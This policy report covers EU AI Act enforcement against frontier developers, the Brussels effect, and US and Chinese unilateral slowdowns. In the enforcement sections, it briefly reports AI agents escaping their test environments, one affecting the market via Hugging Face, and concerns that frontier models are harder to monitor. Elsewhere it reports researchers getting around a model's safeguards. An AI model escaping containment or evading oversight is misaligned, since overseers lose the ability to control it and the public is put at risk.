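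In September the Commission said it was building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Earlier in the year, the Commission could not yet require access to models, so it relied on companies to volunteer it. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI had done so for a new model, and that a spokesman said the Commission would secure access to Anthropic's Mythos after August if it needed to.

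On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents. Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that, although the companies had filed incident reports, the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own AI agents are doing. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

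By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no corrective order, market restriction or fine under the rules for general-purpose models. Formal proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of singling out American companies.

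The EU has used the mildest of its formal powers and has not publicly used the others. Even this mildest power has produced information that most governments could not demand, but the Commission still relies mainly on what the companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain, CeSIA and others urged the EU to use its full range of powers and to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results for itself.

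### Research and testing before release

The Act exempts work done before a model's release, so it might not cover the stage at which the July incidents occurred. Article 2 also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

Other parts of the rules do apply during development. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run. The duties to assess systemic risk and secure the model apply throughout that lifecycle, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The Code likewise requires companies to assess risks during development and to protect the parameters of unreleased models.

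These provisions work together fairly well for a model that a company later sells in Europe, because the company has to manage the model's risks from an early stage and the Commission can ask for the records afterwards. But a company that has not placed a model on the market is not, strictly, its provider, so the provisions work together badly for a model that never goes on sale.

According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act does apply once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, so the companies could challenge the Commission in court. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure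 to assess the risks of internal research.

The Commission might also rely on Article 2, which denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions". That would stretch the wording, since OpenAI and Anthropic meant their tests to stay isolated. In any case, a rule that takes effect when a model escapes is useful for punishing a careless developer after a small accident, but offers much less protection against an accident too large to reverse.

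### Models that stay inside a company

The Act can apply even to a model that a company keeps in-house. In the Commission's view, a company has placed a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, cites a related rule in the Act's preamble, under which a company that builds an unreleased model into a system and sells the system has also placed the model on the market. The firm adds that the Commission has not clarified the limits of this rule.

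Those limits matter greatly for frontier development. Suppose a developer trains model A, never sells it, and uses it for a year to write the software and design the experiments behind model B, which it sells in Europe. The Act clearly covers B, but it covers A only if A's work was "essential" to providing B. The developer could argue that A was a research tool its engineers could have managed without. If the Commission won that argument, it could examine some of the world's most capable systems before anyone outside the company had used them.

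The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, so they do not settle the matter. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, and it cannot do so until a case reaches it. California's law avoids this uncertainty by explicitly covering internal use.

### Military projects

The Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor runs them. Recital 24 justifies this partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states, and partly by the role of international law in military matters. The Code cannot cover these systems either, because it is only a means of showing compliance with the Act.

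The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a company sells a model to European businesses and also supplies it to an army, the civilian product remains under the Act, but a version built only for the army would be exempt. Any secret project of the American or Chinese government would also be exempt, and would have nothing on the European market anyway. The exemption will matter more if governments take over more of frontier development.

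### Developers that stay out of Europe

The Act's rules for AI systems can apply to a foreign company if someone uses the system's output in the EU, even if the company does not sell there. Its duties on systemic risk cover the models inside those systems and apply only if the model is on the EU market. Neither the Code nor the Commission's guidance extends them further. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model and serves only customers in Asia therefore does not have to send the Commission a risk assessment or incident report.

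The Commission's strongest sanction is to take a model off the European market, which has no effect on a developer that has already left. The developer could go on training and running the model elsewhere, so Europeans would lose access to it but remain exposed to its dangers.

A developer can also stay partly out of the EU market by excluding EU use in its terms. The duties then pass to any company that builds the model into a European product. That company may be easier to fine, but it will often be unable to evaluate the original developer's training process or secure that developer's servers.

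### Open-weight copies

Developers that publish their models' parameters are still subject to the Act. It relaxes some paperwork for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk, whose providers have the same duties as providers of closed models with systemic risk. Offering a model for download counts as making it available, so a Chinese company that offers an open-source model with systemic risk to European users is in the same legal position as OpenAI.

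After a developer publishes a model, the Commission can order it to withdraw the model from Europe, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved. Evaluations and safeguards therefore have to work before release. Safeguards are also easier to defeat once people have copies, because a user can retrain the model to remove them.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵. A modification that used 10²² operations, a thousandth of that threshold, would not count even if it removed the safeguards that had made the model acceptable to release. The Commission set the threshold high so that small companies could adapt models without the burdens of a frontier developer.

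## Do developers change their models worldwide to satisfy one region?

The EU can set conditions only for models on its own market, but a company may find it cheaper to meet those conditions everywhere than to run a separate product for Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. If it works for frontier models, the AI Act could change the models people use in Texas or Singapore without a treaty or the US government's consent.

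Apple's handling of the iPhone suggests that companies change their products worldwide to satisfy some regional rules but not others. In 2023 Apple gave new iPhones everywhere the charging port that an EU law would soon require, which spared it from making separate hardware for Europe. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, it at first allowed them only in the EU, which took only a software change.

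### Companies and legislatures

People often use "Brussels effect" for any spread of EU standards. The legal scholar Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four processes. EU law may apply directly to foreign companies, companies may adopt it for their worldwide operations, other legislatures may copy it, and negotiators may write it into international agreements or technical standards. Bradford's theory is mainly about companies. She thinks market forces alone will often lead them to apply an EU rule worldwide.

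Legislatures have been slow to copy the AI Act. Many countries imitated the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found AI laws modelled on the EU's only in Peru and similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample.

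Even a faithful copy of the Act in Peru would have little effect by itself on a developer in California, because the developer could give up its Peruvian customers and lose little revenue. Copies matter more when many countries adopt them, since each new market with the same conditions gives the developer less reason to keep a laxer version for the remaining countries.

### Bradford's conditions

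Bradford's theory has five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving (inelasticity), and serving the region separately must be impractical (non-divisibility).

Europe meets the market-size condition for developers that depend on sales. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) cites the EU's 450 million consumers and the budgets of public bodies that buy AI.

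The Commission has strong legal powers but few specialists to use them. A 2024 study by Czerniawski, summarised in AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), found that regulators had persistent difficulty enforcing the GDPR outside the EU, and argued that the AI Act faces similar limits.

The EU only partly meets the condition that its rules be the strictest. A company that sells everywhere can satisfy every government by following the strictest rule on each point, so EU rules change its conduct elsewhere only where they are the strictest. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU adds most where California requires less, above all through its power to examine a model directly.

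Inelasticity is the condition that frontier AI meets best, at least for sales. A developer that moved abroad, as Koonin warned might happen, would still have to comply with the Act before selling to a bank in Frankfurt.

### The dispute over divisibility

Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that AI rules are easier to confine to one region than data protection rules were. Schwab and colleagues set out his reasoning. To satisfy the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. But a trained model can stay the same in every market while the documents around it change, so a provider can give European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the minimum. The second set of documents costs little compared with building the model.

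Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program, a research group on AI safety, argued in October 2025 that the EU's Code of Practice becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it. The argument is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market is expensive.

The two views are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing risk may eventually require changing the model. He adds that the EU can shape such changes only if it specifies them early enough in development. The disagreement is about whether the Code already requires such changes or mostly requires paperwork.

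Whether a developer applies a European safeguard worldwide also depends on what the safeguard costs outside Europe. Suppose a separate European version of a model would cost $20 million a year to train, test and update. The company would extend the safeguard to all other customers if that cost $5 million a year, but it would keep two versions if the safeguard made the model so much less useful that the company lost $50 million of business elsewhere. So even when separate versions are expensive, the Brussels effect is weakest for the most burdensome measures.

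A limit on the pace of research, which the Code does not contain, would be a special case because a company can't slow down its research for Europe alone. It would have to follow the limit everywhere or leave the European market.

### Which measures travel?

Of the rules a region might impose on developers, security requirements have the most effect elsewhere. A model has the same parameters in Paris and Chicago, so a thief who copies them from a server in Oregon also has the model used in Europe. A company therefore cannot meet its duty to protect a model by guarding only the copies in Europe. Theft adds to catastrophic risk because a thief can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Security requirements help less with open-weight models, which need this protection only until their developers publish them.

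An evaluation done for one region is also relevant to others, because any dangerous ability it finds is present wherever the model is available. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires companies to carry out its risk-management process before major decisions such as a release in the EU. But a company could release a model in the United States in March and finish the European assessment in May. Americans would have used the model for two months by then, and if it was open-weight, copies would have spread worldwide. The Code also requires companies to assess risks during development, which narrows this gap but does not forbid the earlier American release.

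If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, the refusal is part of the model, and Iradukunda's argument applies. Developers could relax other safeguards against misuse by country, such as the separate programs they use to screen questions and answers, and their checks on who their customers are. A screen used only in Europe would do little to protect Europeans, because an attacker could use the model from somewhere else.

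Only governments that ask for the documents receive them. Christoph proposes a standard summary for every evaluation, stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to bring out dangerous behaviour and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether to accept the European test instead of ordering its own. Without a common format, he expects companies to prepare five different packages for five governments. He thinks his approach would work best in countries that import AI, because countries that want their own AI industry may prefer local tests that build up local evaluators.

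Incident reports are the least likely to reach other countries, because a company can report an accident to the AI Office without telling any other government. Other countries benefit if the company then repairs a model they also use, or if the AI Office warns them. In February 2026 Christoph noted that the EU had not fully specified what counts as a serious incident, and that, unlike in aviation regulation, there was no established way to use reports to improve future tests.

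### What company records can show

The largest dataset on companies' responses comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined the public disclosures of 2,973 companies. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13% of them had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those with a framework, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation calls this a visible but not yet broad Brussels effect.

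The percentages correspond to about 96 companies outside the EU, or 3% of the sample, and about 34 of them are American. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so many of these companies may simply be describing a law that binds them. The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the whole sample is based outside the EU. If it were 80%, for example, foreign companies would be much less likely than European ones to cite the Act.

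The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclose. A bank that mentions the Act in its annual report counts as much as a frontier developer, and both can be counted without having made a model safer. The data give some reason to doubt that companies' practices match their disclosures. Foreign companies that cite the Act do better than European ones in areas such as board oversight, but only 12.4% of all companies have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

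Evidence on frontier developers has a different weakness: it does not show whether regulation caused their safety policies. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft of the Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the Code's safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. But the Code's drafters used some existing company policies as models, so the Code could not have caused those policies. Some companies may have written their policies because they expected regulation, but the documents cannot show this.

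CSET nevertheless judges that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both findings can be true, because five companies may each have promised part of a measure without any of them carrying out the whole process. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies typically compared a model's test results with a capability threshold, without estimating the actual risk. The Code goes further by requiring advance limits on risk and published summaries of assessments. If these additions change companies' conduct, the change should appear in how they respond when a model comes close to a limit, but outsiders rarely see those responses.

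California's law took effect in January 2026, five months after the EU's duties for new models, and applies to many of the same companies. An improvement in their safety practices since then could therefore be a response to either law, or to their models' growing ability to do harm.

### Products held back from Europe

When Apple released its new Siri AI assistant in September 2026, it left out iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* adds that Apple did not offer the assistant in China either. By October, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, dots, had launched in the United States but mostly not in the EU, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026).

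These delays are weak evidence about the effects of the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, which it says would force it to give rival AI systems almost unlimited access to users' devices. According to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*, the other side told Reuters that the decision was Apple's alone. Siri AI runs on Macs in the EU, so the obstacle is how Apple connects it to iPhones. Marketplace attributes the wider pattern of delays to European rules on data protection, competition and AI together, and Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) cites privacy law as one cause.

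In 2024 Meta withheld the image-processing versions of its open-weight Llama 3.2 model from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, but released them elsewhere. The AI Act's duties for such models did not yet apply, and the main dispute was about using Europeans' data for training.

In each case the company offered its product in the rest of the world but withheld it from Europe or released it there later. This is the reverse of the Brussels effect. The company loses some European sales, but that does not make the product safer in other countries.

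Worldwide changes that a developer has publicly attributed to EU rules are much harder to find. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy. Days before the service returned, OpenAI let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training, but it did not present this as a response to Italy. It offered some other changes only in Europe. In 2024 Greenleaf cited Anthropic as an example of a company that extends EU rules to its global operations, but the duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect.

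The Brussels effect may exist even though there are no public examples of it. A developer that improves its security to satisfy European law has little reason to say so publicly, especially while the US government is accusing Europe of bullying American companies. But without public examples, the case that developers change their frontier models worldwide still rests mostly on economic reasoning.

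### Leicht's case against market-access law

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that Europe will not be able to enforce conditions for entering its market when they become a real burden, because a frontier developer can enlist the US government against them. He accepts that separate models for Europe are impractical, so a condition for entering a vital market does in effect regulate development. He also calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective way to carry out the Act.

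Leicht thinks this kind of law works best when it attracts little attention. Officials settle the details at a technical level, companies build compliance departments, and by the time politicians object, the rules are hard to remove. He thinks the GDPR succeeded this way. Each later attempt meets opposition sooner, and AI is now too prominent for either government to leave to technical staff. Leicht expects that even a Democratic administration in Washington would not welcome European control over American AI companies.

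He also thinks the attempt does harm. American AI safety campaigners have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European regulation, and European campaigners lose influence at home when they ask their governments to use scarce leverage on a global cause. He would rather countries without frontier developers protected themselves against misuse and economic disruption. He doubts that the information disclosed under the Code adds enough to what California's law requires to justify the effort.

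Some of Leicht's premises are out of date. He wrote before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect and pointed to repeated delays in enforcing the AI Act. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule in August. The EU had postponed only the rules for high-risk uses, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission sent developers its first formal questions soon after enforcement began.

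He may also undervalue compulsory disclosure. As Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* explains, every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on the model. California asks for some of the same information, but only the Commission can check it independently, so the EU rules add to California's provided the Commission does check.

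Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) also defends the Code as a playbook for other governments. If a serious accident made the United States want binding rules quickly, its legislators could start from a text that the leading American companies had already worked with. Leicht dismisses a similar hope for the campaign for UN "red lines" on AI, because he sees no way that Washington would let other countries dictate its policy. The Code has a better chance of influencing American law than a UN declaration, since Congress could borrow its contents without accepting any foreign authority.

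Leicht's central claim remains untested, however. Companies have received questions, but answering them costs little, so this does not show that Europe can impose something expensive. A better test would be an order to retrain a model or take it off the market. Leicht would be wrong if the company complied worldwide and the Commission withstood the American reaction.

### American threats and European enforcement

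The US government began threatening specific European companies over digital rules in December 2025, just after the EU fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful online content. The US Trade Representative warned of fees or restrictions on European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral among those that benefit from the American market, according to Observador's *Washington ameaça UE com retaliações se regulamentação digital europeia não evoluir* (2025). In early 2026, White House official David Sacks likened European regulation to a "digital speed trap" for American companies, and French President Macron predicted an American attack over the regulation within months, according to The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026).

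In July, US lawmakers asked Trump to investigate the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later, the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted that the EU would have to reverse its penalties (Mason, *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*).

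Trump apparently had not opened that investigation four months later. In late November, a Townhall opinion piece, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to open it, partly because he would not need approval from the new Democratic majority in Congress. The threat therefore remains after the midterm elections, although Uuk notes a Financial Times report that EU leaders hope a weakened Trump will be more willing to discuss global rules.

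These disputes have mainly concerned online content and competition, and there is little sign that they changed the EU's timetable for regulating frontier AI. The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models nine days after Trump's threat and began using them the same month. American warnings also did not stop the EU from fining X and Google.

American pressure may have contributed to the EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* raised this possibility in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting back its own AI rules. But European companies had their own strong reasons to want a delay. Chatham House reports that the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause, and that an influential EU report by Mario Draghi had criticised the burden of technology regulation. The EU postponed duties that affect many European employers,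 banks and manufacturers but kept those for frontier models, which fall mostly on American companies. A concession to Washington would more likely have postponed the frontier-model duties and kept the others.

The threats could still influence how severely the Commission acts, and this would be hard to detect from outside. The Commission has imposed no fine under the rules for general-purpose models, but a careful regulator might not have imposed one within four months even without the threats.

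The possible costs give the EU reason for caution. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed a tariff of up to 15% on EU goods, or up to 20% if talks or existing commitments prove unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*. The stated reason is excess manufacturing capacity rather than digital regulation, but Washington could bring AI into the talks. The EU sells roughly €500 billion of goods to the United States each year, so the extra five percentage points could add up to €25 billion a year in duties, which American importers and European exporters would share. Hearings on the tariffs begin on 25 January 2027, around the time when the Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

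## Can the United States or China slow frontier AI by acting alone?

The EU's strongest sanction is to keep a model off the European market. A government that hosts a frontier developer can also require a permit before training starts, inspect data centres, question engineers under oath, and punish a company for how it uses a model it never sells. The United States and China both have this power over their own developers, but so far they have used it mostly to control which models reach customers.

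### State laws in California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers that pass its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on computing in 15 minutes.

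SB 53 covers internal use, but it sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, and California cannot block a training run or a release. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

SB 53 may also change companies' paperwork more than their conduct. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with the law and kept a separate one as its real policy.

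New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it makes AI development more visible without limiting it. Legislators amended it to resemble SB 53 and dropped a clause that would have forbidden the release of unreasonably dangerous models. It is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

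### Washington's control over releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump had until then resisted almost any restriction on AI developers, but his officials began drafting an order on government access to such models. An early draft reportedly asked developers to share them up to 90 days before release. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), Trump pulled the order on 21 May after reportedly raising concerns that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese ones.

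He signed a milder version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Just Security objects that a voluntary system cannot bind developers that don't want to take part.

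Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could compel a company anyway. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released to the public. The department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer the same day.

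Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request and waited about two weeks for approval to release it more widely. The administration finished its framework for such reviews in August but has kept it secret.

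Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without a law from Congress. In October he wrote *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare because the government had still not said which models the framework covers.

If this is a licensing system, it applies to releasing models, not training them. The June directive cut foreign staff off from two models, which may have slowed some work at Anthropic, but the company could still train new ones. Anthropic's promise to coordinate on future models could eventually affect development, though the agreement is private. The secrecy also creates a safety problem. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop telling the government about risks if disclosure can lead to a sudden shutdown.

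In September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of them have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These measures could affect development more directly than the export controls did, because an auditor working inside a company can see a model long before its release. But because the accord is voluntary, the auditors have no power to stop a training run.

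### China's rules for its own developers

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China must use lawful training data and prevent illegal content. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Officials test models before public launch, and much of the testing concerns political content. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material.

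These rules give Beijing firm control over release within China and much less over development. The 2023 measures apply only to generative AI offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover models in training or models used only inside a company. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks. A government-backed safety framework discusses loss of control, but companies do not have to follow it.

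On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Both the draft and the American directive concern who outside the country can have a technology, and neither limits what domestic developers can build.

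China could restrain its developers. It already stops companies from launching services that have not passed its tests, and it could extend the same registration system to large training runs. But China is not in the lead, so a Chinese limit on training would do little to delay the first dangerous models. It would mainly affect the models that follow soon after, as well as US policy, because the US government could no longer cite China's speed to justify its own.

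### How many months ahead is the United States?

Trump pulled the 90-day draft, apparently because of the main objection to one-sided restraint, which is that it lets the rival take the lead. The strength of this objection depends on how large the lead is.

Testers usually measure China's lag by counting the months between a Chinese model's release and that of the earliest American model that performed about as well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. In July it judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out about six months earlier. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports both findings. Finke uses an estimate of around seven months, and Amodei says American companies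 are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

These figures agree fairly well, but they cover only released models. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, so its real lead during those months was larger than release dates suggested. The results also depend on the test. Kimi K3's win in July's coding comparison, for example, does not mean it matched American models at everything else.

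A lead in months is also a poor measure of how far apart the models are, because progress is getting faster. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a developer seven months behind would have to make about twice as much improvement to catch up as it would have at the earlier speed.

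### What a seven-month lead could buy

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace. If American developers stop completely and Chinese developers do not slow down, China catches up in seven months. If American developers continue at half speed, it takes 14 months.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Months until China draws level | Extra months for safety work |
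|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 7 | 7 |
| Half | Full | 14 | 7 |
| Three-quarters | Full | 28 | 7 |
| Half | Four-fifths | 23 | 12 |

The last column shows how much later the United States reaches a given level of capability than it would at full speed. As long as China keeps its pace, this extra time equals the original lead, however the United States spreads it out. In the bottom row, Chinese developers also slow down because they have less to copy, and the United States gains 12 months of extra time from a seven-month lead.

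So the United States would stay ahead throughout each of these periods even if it slowed down, and it could speed up again before they ended. In practice, it would want to keep part of its lead in reserve. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Finke, so a rival with enough chips could add a lot of capacity in that time. If Washington kept four months of its lead as a margin, it could give up the other three.

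A seven-month lead over China would probably not give the United States enough time to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to study how models come to misbehave. If China does not slow down, a seven-month lead is too short to provide even one extra year. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls on chips, which slow China, and to seek some coordination with Beijing.

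The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, thinks even two years would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland writes for the group that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He proposes that the United States pause AI research now, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

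The two sides disagree mainly about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. If the remaining problems take months of careful work, the American lead may last long enough to solve them. If they take a decade, it won't, and one-sided restraint is useful mainly as a way to start negotiations. Neither side can yet show which is true. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and promises that Anthropic will stop if it concludes otherwise, but Mowshowitz notes that Amodei gives no reason for that belief.

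It also matters when a country uses its lead to slow down. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By the same reasoning, a month of study is more useful as models get closer to the dangerous level. But a government that waits until the last moment may already have lost its lead through theft or a Chinese breakthrough.

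A large lead could itself be dangerous, since it might provoke the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman warned of. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that frightened rivals might take more risks in their own AI development to keep up. It suggests that Washington could reassure them, for instance by making public promises that would be damaging to break. But a promise made today may not hold once a country has overwhelming power or a new president. A slower pace might also reassure rivals, but only if they could see that it was happening.

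### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is one of the few slowdowns a frontier developer has undertaken. The company wanted to better protect its models' parameters and improve the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

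Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a computer model in which progress depends on computing power and on the work of both human researchers and AI systems, so better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The forecasters vary the uncertain inputs, simulate development with and without a restriction, and compare the dates at which AI reaches certain milestones.

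Starting a pretraining run later makes little difference in such a model because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic can still run experiments, improve its algorithms and train existing AI models further. When the new run begins, the company can use whatever it has learned since November. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay, but only slightly.

Another of Anthropic's measures could have more effect if it continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this up throughout AI's takeover of AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The effect accumulates because the wait applies to every new model and holds back the AI systems that do the research,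 whereas the six-week delay happens once and affects a single stage of training.

Outsiders cannot check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. The post adds that the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It treats this as evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But investors and regulators still have to rely on the company's own account of how long the delay is.

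### Why a national rule could do more

A company that slows down alone mostly gives up its place to competitors in the same country. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), explains why Anthropic might refuse to slow down further. If a company sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does, it will consider stopping alone a bad bet. An American law would slow all American companies together, so each would have less to fear from the others. They would still have to worry about Chinese developers, but those are further behind.

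Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that pacing has to be predictable, verifiable and shared by all frontier developers. A government can provide all three. It can set the dates in law, send inspectors to check compliance, and keep companies from dropping the rule when a competitor catches up.

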